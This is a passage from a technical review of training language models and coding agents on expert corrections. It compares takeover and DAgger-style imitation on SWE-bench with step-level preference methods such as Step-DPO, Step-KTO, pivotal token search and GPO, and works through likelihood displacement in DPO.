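In the main experiment, the expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The student was a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder that had already been trained on 2,000 of the expert's runs. About 62% of the takeover runs on the first 2,308 training tasks ended in a passing patch.

The benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs. An audit OpenAI published in February 2026 found that some of its tests reject correct solutions, so the scores are useful only for comparing models. The scores also depend on the set-up. A rival model with a published score of 40.2% scored 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues tested it.

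| Further training of the 32B student | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 expert-only runs | 36.0% |
| 961 takeover and 961 expert-only runs | 39.0% |
| 961 takeover and 2,000 expert-only runs | 40.0% |
| Takeover training that includes the student's turns in the loss | 31.8% |
| Takeover training without the repetition filter | 36.4% |

The fairest comparison is between 36.0% and 40.0%, because those models trained on nearly the same number of runs (5,000 and 4,961, counting the first 2,000). The scores differ by 20 tasks. If they came from independent samples of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about three percentage points, so some of the lead could be luck. The lead was similar in a comparison with about 2,000 further runs, with 39.0% for the even mixture and 34.4% for expert-only runs. Chance is less likely to explain the fall to 31.8% when the student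 also trained on its own turns.

The filter removed only 45 runs, or 3.63%, but leaving them in lowered the score by 3.6 percentage points. Some tasks are so easy that an agent can pass the tests despite getting stuck in a loop, and training then reinforces the loop. A second experiment supports this result, using a 7-billion-parameter student, an open 32-billion-parameter expert and SWE-bench Lite, another selection of tasks from the same benchmark. Takeover training raised the score from 13.3% to 17%, but without the filter the score fell to 11%. Including the student's turns in the loss left the score at 17% here.

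Lauffer and colleagues also trained the students on their own successful runs, with no expert involved. This barely helped the smaller student and severely lowered the larger one's score.

To test the effect of switch time, they trained three models, each on 372 takeover runs and 372 expert-only runs. The model trained with switches at turns 0–6 solved 31% of tasks, compared with 32.4% for turns 7–15 and 32.6% for turns 16–30. They conclude that later switches improve the model more. This order fits the theory, since later switches start from states further along the student's own path, but the best and worst models differ by only eight solved tasks.

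The evidence that the student's path diverges from the expert's is stronger. The researchers used another model to convert each run's history into numbers at every turn, then measured the distance between the student's histories and the expert's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then rose more slowly. The students in this test had already trained on the expert's runs, so imitation had not removed the divergence.

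GPT-5 then read the last 20 turns of each failed run and assigned a cause. Before the further training, it attributed 40.8% of the failed runs that ended in a patch to not following instructions. That share fell to 24.2% after training on the best mixture and 22.8% after expert-only training, while the share attributed to plain wrong solutions rose from 44.7% to almost 60% with either kind of training. Among runs that ended without a patch, the share attributed to loops fell from 58.0% to 53.7% with the mixture and 50.0% with expert-only runs. Takeover training led to more solved tasks, but it did not change the pattern of failures much more than expert-only training did.

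### Asking the expert at every turn

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original algorithm. At each turn, either the student or the expert is chosen at random to act, and the student's share of turns grows during training. The expert labels every turn, whoever acts, and the student trains on all of these labels.

They compare this with a takeover version, in which the student acts up to a given turn and the expert finishes. Unlike the on-policy expert corrections, this version also includes expert labels for the student's turns, and the published algorithm doesn't check whether the run succeeded. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the expert was Qwen3-Coder with 30 billion. The table gives scores on the 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks they could run.

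| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Expert-only runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Takeover with labels | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-by-turn mixture with labels | 27.3% | 29.8% |

In on-policy distillation, the student acts alone and learns to match the expert's probabilities for each token. This requires access to those probabilities, which many commercial providers don't offer. The reinforcement learning run used only 293 training tasks, so its low scores are weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

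The turn-by-turn mixture beat the takeover version by 13 tasks with the smaller student and 12 with the larger one. This may be because the expert takes every action after a takeover, whereas in the mixture the student keeps acting, and making mistakes, until the end. The lead is small for a test of this size, but it appeared with both students.

Li and colleagues also measured how far the 4B student's token probabilities were from the expert's in text the student had written. With expert-only training, the gap fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With either of their own methods, it stayed near 0.10. The theory predicts this difference, because only their methods give the student labels in its own states.

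Their analysis of failures is less reliable. They attribute 57.5% of the mixture-trained student's runs without a patch to the text growing too long. But only about ten of the 466 runs (2.1%) ended without a patch, and no whole number out of ten gives 57.5%.

Having the expert label every turn is practical when the expert is a cheap model. A person would have to read every turn of a long run and write an action for each, even where the student needed no help. In a takeover, the person works only from the switch onwards but has to finish the task.

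### Experts that know more than the student

An expert may have to recover from mistakes it would never have made, which can be harder than doing the task from the beginning. Choudhury and Sodhi (2024), in *Better than Your Teacher*, make this easier by giving the expert information that the student won't have when deployed. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, their expert knows where every object is. In a shopping test, it knows a product that meets the request.

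The LEAP method first trains a student on the expert's demonstrations. The student then attempts the tasks, and the expert rewrites the reasoning and actions in failed runs. The paper's introduction describes correcting only key steps, but in its algorithm the expert corrects every step. The student trains on the pooled corrections, and the cycle repeats.

With GPT-4o as the expert, one round raised an 8-billion-parameter student from 65.7% to 91.0% on unfamiliar ALFWorld games. GPT-4o itself solved only 65.7% without the extra information. The student's score fell to 83.6% in the second round and rose to 91.8% in the third, so it is worth testing the model after every round and keeping the best version. The student also reached 91.8% after two rounds as its own expert with the same extra information. In this game, the information seems to matter more than the strength of the expert, much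 as InT's corrections depended on the reference solution. The gain was smaller on command-line tasks, where one round raised an 8B student from 41.4% to 49.9%, while GPT-4o solved 71.3%.

The expert can also use too much of what it knows. If it sends the student straight to the right drawer because it knows that the phone is there, the student learns to act on knowledge it doesn't have. Choudhury and Sodhi express the trade-off in terms of reward, so that here a higher J is better:

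J(student) / T ≥ J(expert) / T − H(ε + γ)

Like u above, H measures how hard it is to recover from a mistake. ε is the gap between the expert's choices and those of the best student that lacks the extra information, and γ shrinks as the rounds continue. When the expert uses more of this information, its own result improves, but ε grows.

They tested this with five prompts that told the expert to use progressively more of its information. The student reached 73.1% with the expert that used the least, 91% with the middle one, and 5.2% with the one that used the most, which was below the 65.7% it started with. The best corrections gave the right action with a reason that the student could have thought of, for instance that kettles are usually on the stove.

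Choudhury and Sodhi also tried DPO on the corrections. After one round on familiar games, fine-tuning raised the score from 68.6% to 96.4%, while DPO reached only 74.3%. They suggest that fine-tuning uses corrections more aggressively because it favours the expert's step over every alternative.

### Whether to train on the student's part

DAgger and LEAP use the student's own steps only as context, never as training targets, and so do both methods that Li and colleagues tested. Lauffer and colleagues found that training on those steps as well cancelled almost the entire gain for the larger student. But InT benefited from training on them. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, including the prefix in the loss raised the number of problems solved from 162 to 202 out of 235.

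The most obvious explanation is prefix quality. InT's prefixes contain only steps that passed a comparison with a reference solution. A takeover prefix ends at a random turn, and nobody checks it. The final tests check only the patch, and in the yamllint example the student's 29 turns contributed almost nothing to the patch.

The failure categories fit this explanation. When the loss included the student's turns, failures to follow instructions made up 47.0% of failed patches, a larger share than before the training. Including those turns also seems to have done harm. If that model also trained on the 2,000 expert-only runs, as the comparison implies, it would have done better without the takeover runs, since training on about 2,000 expert-only runs gave 34.4%. But unchecked prefixes don't easily explain why including the student's turns made no difference to the smaller student. That student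 and its expert had both learned from Claude's runs, so their turns may have been more alike.

The length of the text after the prefix could also matter. InT's single-step correction depends on the beginning it was written for. An expert's ending can run for dozens of turns, and much of it, such as reproducing the bug and running the tests, is useful after almost any beginning. The takeover training also made about 555 updates (2,961 runs, three passes, batches of 16), compared with about 67 in InT's main run, which gave the model much more opportunity to absorb its own habits.

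Finally, Lauffer and colleagues tested on new bugs, while the InT comparison may have used problems on which the models had trained. Learning a saved beginning helps a model that faces the same problem again, but may be of little use on a new one. The kind of task may also matter, because a line of algebra is usually right or wrong, while opening a file at worst wastes time.

An experiment could separate these explanations by varying three things with the same student:

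- The prefix ends just before the first confirmed error or at a random point.
- A single short correction or a complete expert ending follows it.
- The prefix counts toward the loss or serves only as context.

This makes eight models for mathematics and eight for software. All should receive the same number of updates and the same total weight on the expert's tokens, and each should be trained several times to show how much results vary by chance. The tests should include both training problems and new ones. If the quality of the prefix is what matters, training on the prefix should do harm only when the cut was made at random. If the length of the ending is what matters, training on the prefix should help only when the correction that follows is short. A benefit that appears only on training problems would suggest that the model had memorised the prefixes. If mathematics and software still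 gave different results under the same conditions, the kind of task would have to be part of the explanation.

An easier first test could reuse the 961 takeover runs. A judge would mark the first mistaken or wasted turn in the student's part of each run, and the loss would cover the student's turns before that point and the expert's ending. A score near 40% would suggest that the unchecked turns had caused the damage, while a score near 32% would mean that training on even the student's good turns is harmful.

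## Preference optimisation on outputs that share a beginning

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, preference training also uses the text that the correction replaced. In the pen example, after the prefix "3 × 12 = 36", the chosen text is "36 + 5 = 41" and the rejected text is "36 + 5 = 31".

### Why the shared beginning cancels

The DPO loss compares the log-ratios of the two texts. Let p be the prefix, c⁺ the correction and c⁻ the wrong step. Since the probability of a text is a product over its tokens, the log-ratio of the chosen text splits into two terms:

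log( π(p, c⁺ | x) / π_ref(p, c⁺ | x) ) = log( π(p | x) / π_ref(p | x) ) + log( π(c⁺ | x, p) / π_ref(c⁺ | x, p) )

The log-ratio of the rejected text splits the same way, and its first term is identical because both texts start with the same tokens after the same prompt. DPO subtracts one log-ratio from the other, so the prefix terms cancel and the loss becomes

−log σ( β [ log( π(c⁺ | x, p) / π_ref(c⁺ | x, p) ) − log( π(c⁻ | x, p) / π_ref(c⁻ | x, p) ) ] )

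This is the ordinary DPO loss for a prompt consisting of x and p, with the two steps as the answers. A developer can leave the prefix in both texts or move it into the prompt, and the updates will be the same apart from rounding. (Losses that divide each text's log-probability by its length, such as SimPO, don't have this property. If the two texts differ in length, part of the prefix term remains, so the prefix should go in the prompt.)

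Because of the cancellation, DPO doesn't penalise the correct multiplication for the wrong addition that followed it, but it doesn't make the multiplication more likely either. InT solved more problems when the fine-tuning loss included the prefix, and a developer using DPO has to add a separate supervised term to train on the prefix. The probability of the prefix may still drift during training, since the same parameters produce all of the model's text.

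### A worked loss

The cancellation covers every token before the first one that differs, so "36 + 5 =" also cancels and only "41" and "31" remain. Suppose the model gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6 before training. If training then changes the log-ratios to +2 and −3 nats (units of natural logarithm), as in the earlier DPO example, the probability of "41" rises by a factor of 7.4 to 0.74, and that of "31" falls by a factor of 20 to 0.03. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.474.

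The model now usually gets the sum right, but the loss has fallen by only about a third. The factor that scales each update has only fallen from 0.5 to σ(−0.5) ≈ 0.38, so DPO keeps widening the gap between the log-ratios. To reach a loss of 0.1, that gap would have to be 22.5 nats. The probability of "41" can't exceed 1, so it can contribute at most 2.3 nats. The other 20 would have to come from making "31" about 600 million times less probable than at the start.

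### Identical text after the correction does not cancel

Sometimes a person edits one passage of a finished answer and keeps the rest, so the two versions also share an ending. The step-by-step edits of CH-Wang and colleagues produce pairs like this. Let z be the shared ending. It adds the following to the bracket in the loss:

log( π(z | x, p, c⁺) / π_ref(z | x, p, c⁺) ) − log( π(z | x, p, c⁻) / π_ref(z | x, p, c⁻) )

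The same sentence z can have different probabilities in the two outputs because different text comes before it. Say z is "There are 41 pens." The model might give it a probability of 0.9 after the correct sum and 0.05 after the wrong one, where writing it would mean recovering from the mistake. Both log-ratios start at 0, so z doesn't change the initial loss, but it does change the updates. Its log-probability can rise by only about 0.1 nats after the correct sum but can fall without limit after the wrong one, so training on z mostly teaches the model not to recover.

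A neutral sentence such as "Each pen costs 2 euros" causes a milder problem, because training needlessly makes the model less likely to write it after an error. A developer can avoid both effects by cutting the two texts after the step that differs or by masking the shared ending.

### Cutting both texts at the same point

The two sides of a correction record often differ in length. For example, the correction may be 20 tokens long and the discarded text 900, because the discarded text runs to the end of the answer. DPO sums log-ratios over tokens, so the longer side can dominate the loss. Lowering the log-probability of each discarded token by 0.01 nats widens the gap between the two sums by 9 nats, while raising that of each correction token by 0.1 nats widens it by only 2. The model can therefore reduce the loss by becoming slightly less likely to write anything resembling the discarded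 text, including any correct lines in it.

The end token adds another complication:

- If only the chosen text has one, the model learns to stop right after the correction.
- If only the rejected text has one, the model becomes less likely to stop at all.
- If both have one, the end tokens follow different text and don't cancel, so the model still learns to stop too early.

The simplest solution is to cut both texts after the differing step and leave out the end token, unless the answer ends there. The alternative is to let both run to a natural ending, which keeps the lengths closer but reintroduces hundreds of tokens that have little to do with the mistake.

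### Step-DPO

Step-DPO (Lai and colleagues, 2024) trains on pairs of single steps that follow the same beginning. A person or GPT-4 finds the first wrong step in a failed solution. The method keeps the steps before it, samples new continuations until one is correct, and pairs the first step of that continuation with the wrong step. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Full-Step-DPO* that Step-DPO was meant to stop DPO from penalising the correct steps before an error.

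They tested it on the 5,000 problems of the MATH test set, alongside DPO on complete solutions and their own method. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 24.8 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 32.6 | 23.4 | 31.8 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 51.7 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 53.2 |
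| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 53.9 | 20.0 | 54.9 | 55.4 |

Step-DPO's main benefit here is that it avoids the damage DPO did. After DPO on complete solutions, Qwen2-7B lost 34 percentage points on MATH and 61 on GSM8K, a set of easier school problems. Step-DPO changed the MATH scores by about one point in either direction, which is not much more than the sampling error on a test of this size. For two of the four models, Xu and colleagues used the Step-DPO team's released versions, so poor retraining can't explain why their gains were small.

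### Weighting every step

Full-Step-DPO pairs complete solutions again but gives each step its own weight in the update. A second model scores each step from 0 to 1. If rᵢ is the score of step i, the weights are

αᵢ = exp(γ rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(γ rⱼ) in the chosen solution

αᵢ = exp(−γ rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−γ rⱼ) in the rejected solution

The update thus concentrates on the best steps of the good solution and the worst steps of the bad one, and γ controls how strongly.

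The scores need no human labels. The training program samples 32 solutions per problem and labels every step 1 if its solution reaches the right answer and 0 if it doesn't, so a correct step such as "3 × 12 = 36" gets a 0 when the final answer is wrong. Individual labels are often unfair, but over many solutions the scorer learns roughly how often each kind of step leads to success. Collecting this data took 8.5 hours on an A100 graphics chip. Estimating each step more carefully, with several continuations, took far more computing and changed accuracy by only about one percentage point. For each problem, the method pairs each of the four correct solutions with the highest average scores with each of the four incorrect solutions with the lowest, giving 16 pairs.

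With γ at 0.5, the value used in the experiments, a step scored 1 gets at most 1.65 times the weight of a step scored 0, so the method stays close to equal weighting. Xu and colleagues describe equal weighting as the same as ordinary DPO, but their weights add up to one in each solution, so the update averages over steps, whereas DPO sums over them. Averaging removes much of the advantage of longer texts, and some of the gain over DPO may come from this change alone. The scores also seem to contribute, since accuracy fell when γ was much lower or higher.

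These weights also stop the shared beginning from cancelling out. Suppose both solutions begin with "3 × 12 = 36", which scores 0.9. The chosen solution continues with "36 + 5 = 41", which also scores 0.9, and the rejected one with "36 + 5 = 31", which scores 0.1. The multiplication has a weight of 0.50 in the chosen solution and 0.40 in the rejected one, so training slightly raises its probability.

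Full-Step-DPO beat Step-DPO by 1.6 and 3.2 points on the two weaker models, but by only 0.3 and 0.5 points on the two stronger ones, and these smaller differences could be chance. It also led for all four models on 385 problems from a Chinese university entrance exam, by 0.5 to 5.4 points.

### Labelling steps without pairs

A person may reject a step without writing a better one. DPO can't use such a record, but Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) can, because it needs only a label of good or bad for each text. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Step-KTO*, apply it to single steps. For a step s, let r be the log-ratio

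r = log( π(s | x, earlier steps) / π_ref(s | x, earlier steps) )

The loss for that step is

λ [1 − σ( β (r − z₀) )] if the step is right

λ [1 − σ( β (z₀ − r) )] if it is wrong

Here z₀ measures how far the model has drifted from the reference model on average, and λ is a weight that can differ between right and wrong steps. Training raises the probability of right steps relative to that average drift and lowers the probability of wrong ones. The method adds a similar loss for the complete solution, based on its final answer. In the failed pen solution, the step loss raises the probability of the multiplication while the loss for the whole solution lowers it, so the step loss at least partly protects a correct step in a bad solution.

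For each problem, the model being trained writes eight solutions, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which is given the reference solution, judges every step. The program drops a problem if all eight answers are right, and adds the reference solution as a good example if all are wrong. The researchers put Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct through up to three rounds of sampling and training, and compared Step-KTO directly with Step-DPO on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH test set.

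| Training | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 53.4% | 53.4% |
| Step-DPO | 56.8% | Not run |
| KTO on complete solutions | 56.2% | 60.6% |
| DPO on complete solutions, with a supervised term | 58.2% | 55.4% |
| Step-KTO | 59.4% | 63.2% |

The fair comparison is 59.4% against 56.8%, a difference of 13 problems. If the scores came from independent samples of problems, the standard error of the difference would be about three percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. On a second test of 40 problems, the starting model solved 14, while after one round of training Step-DPO solved 11 and Step-KTO nine. Training on complete solutions also scored higher than Step-DPO on MATH-500 once the loss had a supervised term, which suggests that short pairs aren't the only way to prevent the damage that Xu and colleagues saw.

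Lin and colleagues also checked whether solutions with correct answers used sound reasoning. Another model found a wrong step in 27.3% of such solutions from the starting model. The share fell to 19.9% with Step-KTO and 21.1% with KTO on complete solutions, so most of the improvement didn't depend on step labels.

### Letting the model compare its own steps

Both Step-DPO and Step-KTO need a way to judge whether a step is right. In Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, the model being trained does the judging, after initial training on judgements by OpenAI's o1. It writes six candidates for the next step and compares every pair. The candidate with the most wins becomes the chosen text, and the one with the fewest the rejected text. The chosen step is then added to the prefix and the process repeats, so one solution yields a pair at every step. If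 all six candidates tie, the program goes back a step.

Three rounds of step-level DPO on these pairs raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on six mathematics tests from 51.3% to 55.7%. Using the same model to judge complete answers raised the average from 51.9% to 53.1%. The step-level method raised a 72-billion-parameter model's average from 55.9% to 60.6%, but about four-fifths of that gain came from eight more problems solved on two small tests. The model's score on MATH rose by only one point.

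Unlike the pairs in Step-DPO, these pairs don't show whether either step is correct. The preferred step may still be wrong, and the rejected one may be correct but clumsy. Zhang and colleagues chose comparisons because their model was more consistent when comparing two steps than when assigning scores.

### Pivotal token search

Microsoft researchers made the differing part as short as possible. Abdin, Aneja and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, describe pivotal token search, which finds single tokens that sharply change the chance of a correct answer. It works as follows:

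1. The model writes a complete answer to a question with a known solution.
2. The program estimates the chance of success at the start and the end of the answer by sampling continuations and checking their results.
3. If the two estimates differ by more than a set threshold, the program splits the text in half and repeats the test on each half.
4. It stops splitting a piece when the change is small or only one token remains. A single token with a large change is pivotal.
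5. The text before that token becomes the prompt. A token that raises the chance of success becomes the chosen text, and one that lowers it becomes the rejected text.

In a failed solution to the pen problem, the chance of success might be 0.9 after "3 × 12 = 36", still 0.9 after "36 + 5 =", and 0.02 after "31". The search ends at "31" and pairs it with "41" from another continuation. For an answer of about 1,000 tokens with one pivotal token, the search takes around a dozen estimates, compared with 1,000 if the program tested every position. The search can miss a pivotal token if the chance of success falls and recovers within the same piece, because the estimates at the two ends are then similar.

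An example in the report shows how a pivotal token differs from an unlikely one. GPT-4o solved a competition problem from the start 31% of the time. In one successful solution, choosing the word "negative", which had a probability of 0.31, sharply raised the chance of success. A later choice with a probability of 0.12 sharply lowered it, but the model still reached the right answer. If DPO used the whole solution as a chosen text, it would reinforce that harmful choice strongly, because the choice was improbable.

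The researchers built about 247,000 pairs this way, mostly from multiple-choice questions and mathematics. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time, since pivotal tokens are rare in very easy or very hard ones. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained Phi-4 on these pairs, then on about 850,000 pairs of complete answers, most of them ranked by GPT-4o.

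| Training | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 77.1% | 47.3% |
| Then pivotal tokens | 80.5% | 53.6% |
| Then complete answers, without pivotal tokens | 77.6% | 52.4% |
| Then pivotal tokens, followed by complete answers | 80.4% | 56.1% |

On MATH, all of the gain came from the pivotal pairs, but they lowered the score on a test of following precise instructions from 66.2% to 63.0%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of short pairs, because the pivotal pairs relied on known answers, whereas GPT-4o ranked the complete answers partly on style and detail. A cleaner test would build complete pairs from the same samples that the search had checked.

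### What a preference between unfinished texts means

A labeller comparing two unfinished texts can judge quality so far, meaning whether the text is correct and clear up to this point, or expected result, meaning how likely the answer is to turn out well if the model continues from here. Some comparisons come out the same by any standard. For example, "36 + 5 = 41" is always better than "36 + 5 = 31". Other comparisons depend on the standard, because a correct step that doesn't help solve the problem does well on quality so far but badly on expected result.

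Research on learning from preferences similarly distinguishes two ways people might judge a fragment. They might judge it by its partial return, which is the sum of the rewards earned within it, or by its regret, which is how much worse its decisions were than the best ones available. Contrastive preference learning, a method from 2023, assumes people judge by regret and trains directly on comparisons between fragments, without a reward model.

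Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CPL*, show which of these standards fits DPO. (Their abbreviation stands for critical plan step learning, a different method.) Let s be the prompt and text so far, c the next step and s′ the text after it. Let r(s, c) be the reward for the step itself and V\*(s) the future reward that the best possible model can expect from s, allowing for the penalty on drifting from the reference model. That best model satisfies

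π\*(c | s) = exp( [Q\*(s, c) − V\*(s)] / β )

where Q\*(s, c) = r(s, c) + β log π_ref(c | s) + V\*(s′). Taking logarithms, multiplying by β and moving the reference term to the left gives

β log( π\*(c | s) / π_ref(c | s) ) = r(s, c) + V\*(s′) − V\*(s)

The right-hand side is the advantage of the step, made up of its own reward and the change in expected future reward. For two steps after the same prefix, V\*(s) is the same and cancels, just as the prefix terms did. The difference between the two log-ratios, multiplied by β, then stands for

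[r(s, c⁺) + V\*(s′⁺)] − [r(s, c⁻) + V\*(s′⁻)]

where s′⁺ and s′⁻ are the texts after the chosen and rejected steps. Ordinary DPO on single steps is therefore consistent with labels based on the expected result. If labellers judge only the quality of the step itself, the loss should subtract the difference in future value, and this is what the loss in *CPL* does:

−log σ( β log( π(c⁺ | s) / π_ref(c⁺ | s) ) − V(s′⁺) − β log( π(c⁻ | s) / π_ref(c⁻ | s) ) + V(s′⁻) )

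The method's labels don't fit this derivation well. The method explores a tree of possible steps and prefers steps with an estimated value above 0 to those below 0, so its labels reflect the expected result. If only the final answer earns a reward, two intermediate steps both have a reward of 0, and labels based on those rewards alone would be random.

The added values act as a margin that makes the model separate two steps more when their values differ more. The first update is scaled by 0.80 if the values differ by 1.4, and by 0.52 if they differ by 0.1. The complete method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH by 6.5 percentage points, but it also included supervised fine-tuning on the successful paths, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of the margin alone.

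### When a correct step has a low value

The expected result of a step depends on who continues the solution. Suppose a labeller has to choose between two first steps for adding the odd numbers from 1 to 99. Both steps are true, and the success rates are invented for illustration.

| First step | A strong model then succeeds | A weak model then succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| "The first n odd numbers add up to n²" | 98% | 30% |
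| "1 + 99 = 100, 3 + 97 = 100, and so on" | 95% | 60% |

The first step is more elegant, but the model still has to work out that n is 50, and a weak model may use 99 instead. If the weak model chooses the first step 20% of the time and the second 80%, it solves the problem in 54% of attempts. If an expert prefers the first step and training on that preference reverses the proportions, accuracy falls to 36%, even though the expert never approved a false statement.

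Abdin and colleagues found that many pivotal tokens led the model to a less reliable approach without being mistakes. For one equation, cross-multiplying and multiplying both sides by each denominator in turn were equally valid, but the model succeeded more often after cross-multiplying.

Labellers therefore need to know whether to judge the text so far or what the model is likely to do next. People can't easily predict what the model will do, so it's better to measure this by sampling continuations. InT's filter does this when it discards a correction that never leads the model to a right answer. The measurements also go out of date as the model learns. Once the weak model has learned to find n, the elegant step may become the better choice, and the old preference pair would then favour the worse step.

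### GPO and weighted likelihood

Guided pivotal optimisation, from *GPO* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), uses estimated chances of success to choose where two outputs should diverge. The method splits an output into steps and samples four continuations after each to estimate the chance of success. A step's advantage is the change in that chance, and the step with the largest advantage counts as critical. The model then continues from there to produce one successful and one failed ending, which form a DPO pair.

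A 7-billion-parameter model scored 86.8% on MATH-500 after this training, compared with 82.4% after ordinary DPO and 71.6% before either kind of training. Scores on the other six tests were also higher, by one to seven points, averaged over three training runs. Preparing the data took 1.8 times as long. In a test with reinforcement learning, resuming from the critical step gave 87.9%, while resuming from a random step gave 79.9%, hardly better than the 79.6% without resuming.

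Four continuations give a noisy estimate of the chance of success. If the true chance stayed at 50% throughout a 30-step solution, luck alone would produce about one apparent jump of 75 percentage points or more. Some of the steps identified as critical are therefore probably not critical, which fits the finding that accuracy generally improved with more continuations, up to about 12.

Yu and colleagues also prove a theorem about DPO on pairs of single steps. If the labels depend on each step's advantage A, then the best model under the DPO loss is the same as the one that maximises

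E[ Σᵢ log π(yᵢ | x, y₀ … yᵢ₋₁) × exp( A(yᵢ) / β ) ]

where the reference model samples the steps yᵢ. This is supervised fine-tuning on the reference model's own steps, with a larger weight for steps that improve the chance of success. The reason is that both objectives have the same solution, in which the probability of a step is proportional to π_ref(yᵢ | x, y₀ … yᵢ₋₁) × exp( A(yᵢ) / β ).

In the pen example, suppose the model writes "41" with probability 0.1 and every other number leads to failure. The average chance of success is then 0.1, so "41" has an advantage of +0.9 and every other number has an advantage of −0.1. The best model writes "41" 23% of the time with β at 1, and more than 99.9% of the time with β at 0.1.

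The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The reference model writes the prefix and both of the steps that follow it.
- The labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, with the advantage as the reward, so the better step wins with probability σ(A⁺ − A⁻).
- Training reaches the true minimum of the loss, which takes enough data and a flexible enough model.

GPO's algorithm doesn't quite match the theorem, because it pairs complete endings instead of single steps. As printed, the algorithm also includes the critical step in both outputs, so that step's terms cancel in the DPO loss and DPO never trains on it directly.

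Human corrections don't meet the first assumption, because a person writes the chosen step. The second also fails for clear mistakes. The advantages of "41" and "31" differ by 1, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that a labeller will prefer "41" only 73% of the time, but labellers who can add will prefer it almost every time. If labellers always choose "41", the DPO loss has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios grows, whatever the value of β. The final model then depends on when the developer stops training.

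## Why nearly identical pairs can make preference training fail

When a developer runs DPO on small corrections, the loss can fall steadily while the model becomes less likely to write the corrections. If the original and corrected texts are alike, training that makes the original less likely can also make the correction less likely. The loss still falls as long as the original's probability drops by a larger factor.

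### The same loss with a worse model

In the earlier DPO calculation for the pen example, training made "41" more likely. The table sets that result beside another in which both numbers lose probability, again with β at 0.1:

| | Before training | "41" rises | Both fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio of "41" (nats) | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| Log-ratio of "31" (nats) | 0 | −3 | −7 |
| Probability of "41" | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.014 |
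| Probability of "31" | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.0005 |
| Probability of anything else | 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.986 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.474 | 0.474 |

The gap is 5 nats in both cases, so the loss is the same. In the last column, the model has almost stopped making the original mistake, but 98.6% of the time it writes something that appears in neither text. This is harmless if it writes "forty-one", but if it writes "51", the training has replaced one wrong answer with another.

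In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of the chosen text. The displacement is benign if the probability moves to equally good texts, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. In mathematics only a few continuations are correct, so almost any displacement is harmful.

### How similar texts pull each other down

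Razin and colleagues produced the effect by having models say in one word whether they agreed with a statement. They fine-tuned each model on the chosen words, then ran DPO on a single random prompt, and repeated this ten times. The table gives the lowest probability that the chosen word reached during training, averaged over the ten runs.

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen word | Words that gained |
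|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another form of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

The probability went to harmless variants when the two words had opposite meanings, but when they had similar meanings, some of it went to words that meant the opposite of both.

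The explanation lies in how a model scores tokens. It turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding h, and it stores another list, W, for each token in its vocabulary. A token's score is the inner product h · W, which multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. Higher scores mean higher probabilities. For a chosen token a and a rejected token b, the gap in log-probability is

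h · (W_a − W_b)

Training widens this gap by moving h in the direction W_a − W_b, which changes the score of every token z in proportion to W_z · (W_a − W_b).

Suppose each list has just one number, which measures how affirmative a word is: 2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −3 for "Never". Preferring "No" to "Never" gives a direction of −2 − (−3) = +1. If h increases by 1, the score of "Yes" rises by 2, that of "No" falls by 2 and that of "Never" falls by 3. So "No" gains one point on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains four points on "No".

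Training also adjusts the W lists, which raises the chosen token's score, so the result depends on which effect is stronger. For one-token answers, Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token can lose probability only if h changes.

### Similar wording and similar representation

Longer texts have a hidden embedding before every token. Let S⁺ be the sum of these embeddings over the chosen text and S⁻ the sum over the rejected text. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

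CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − S⁺ · S⁺

A higher score means the model represents the two texts more similarly, and the theory then predicts a larger fall in the probability of the chosen text. Calculating the score takes one pass through the data and no training.

Razin and colleagues tested the prediction on UltraFeedback, a general set of preference pairs. They sorted pairs by score into five groups of 512 and trained a model on each. The groups ranked in exactly the same order by score as by size of fall. Grouping the pairs by edit distance, which counts changes in wording, didn't predict the falls. "No" and "Never" are spelled differently but close in meaning, and two refusals can share hardly any words. However, earlier controlled experiments produced displacement with very small edits, so a small edit distance can still be a warning sign in a dataset made up entirely of corrections.

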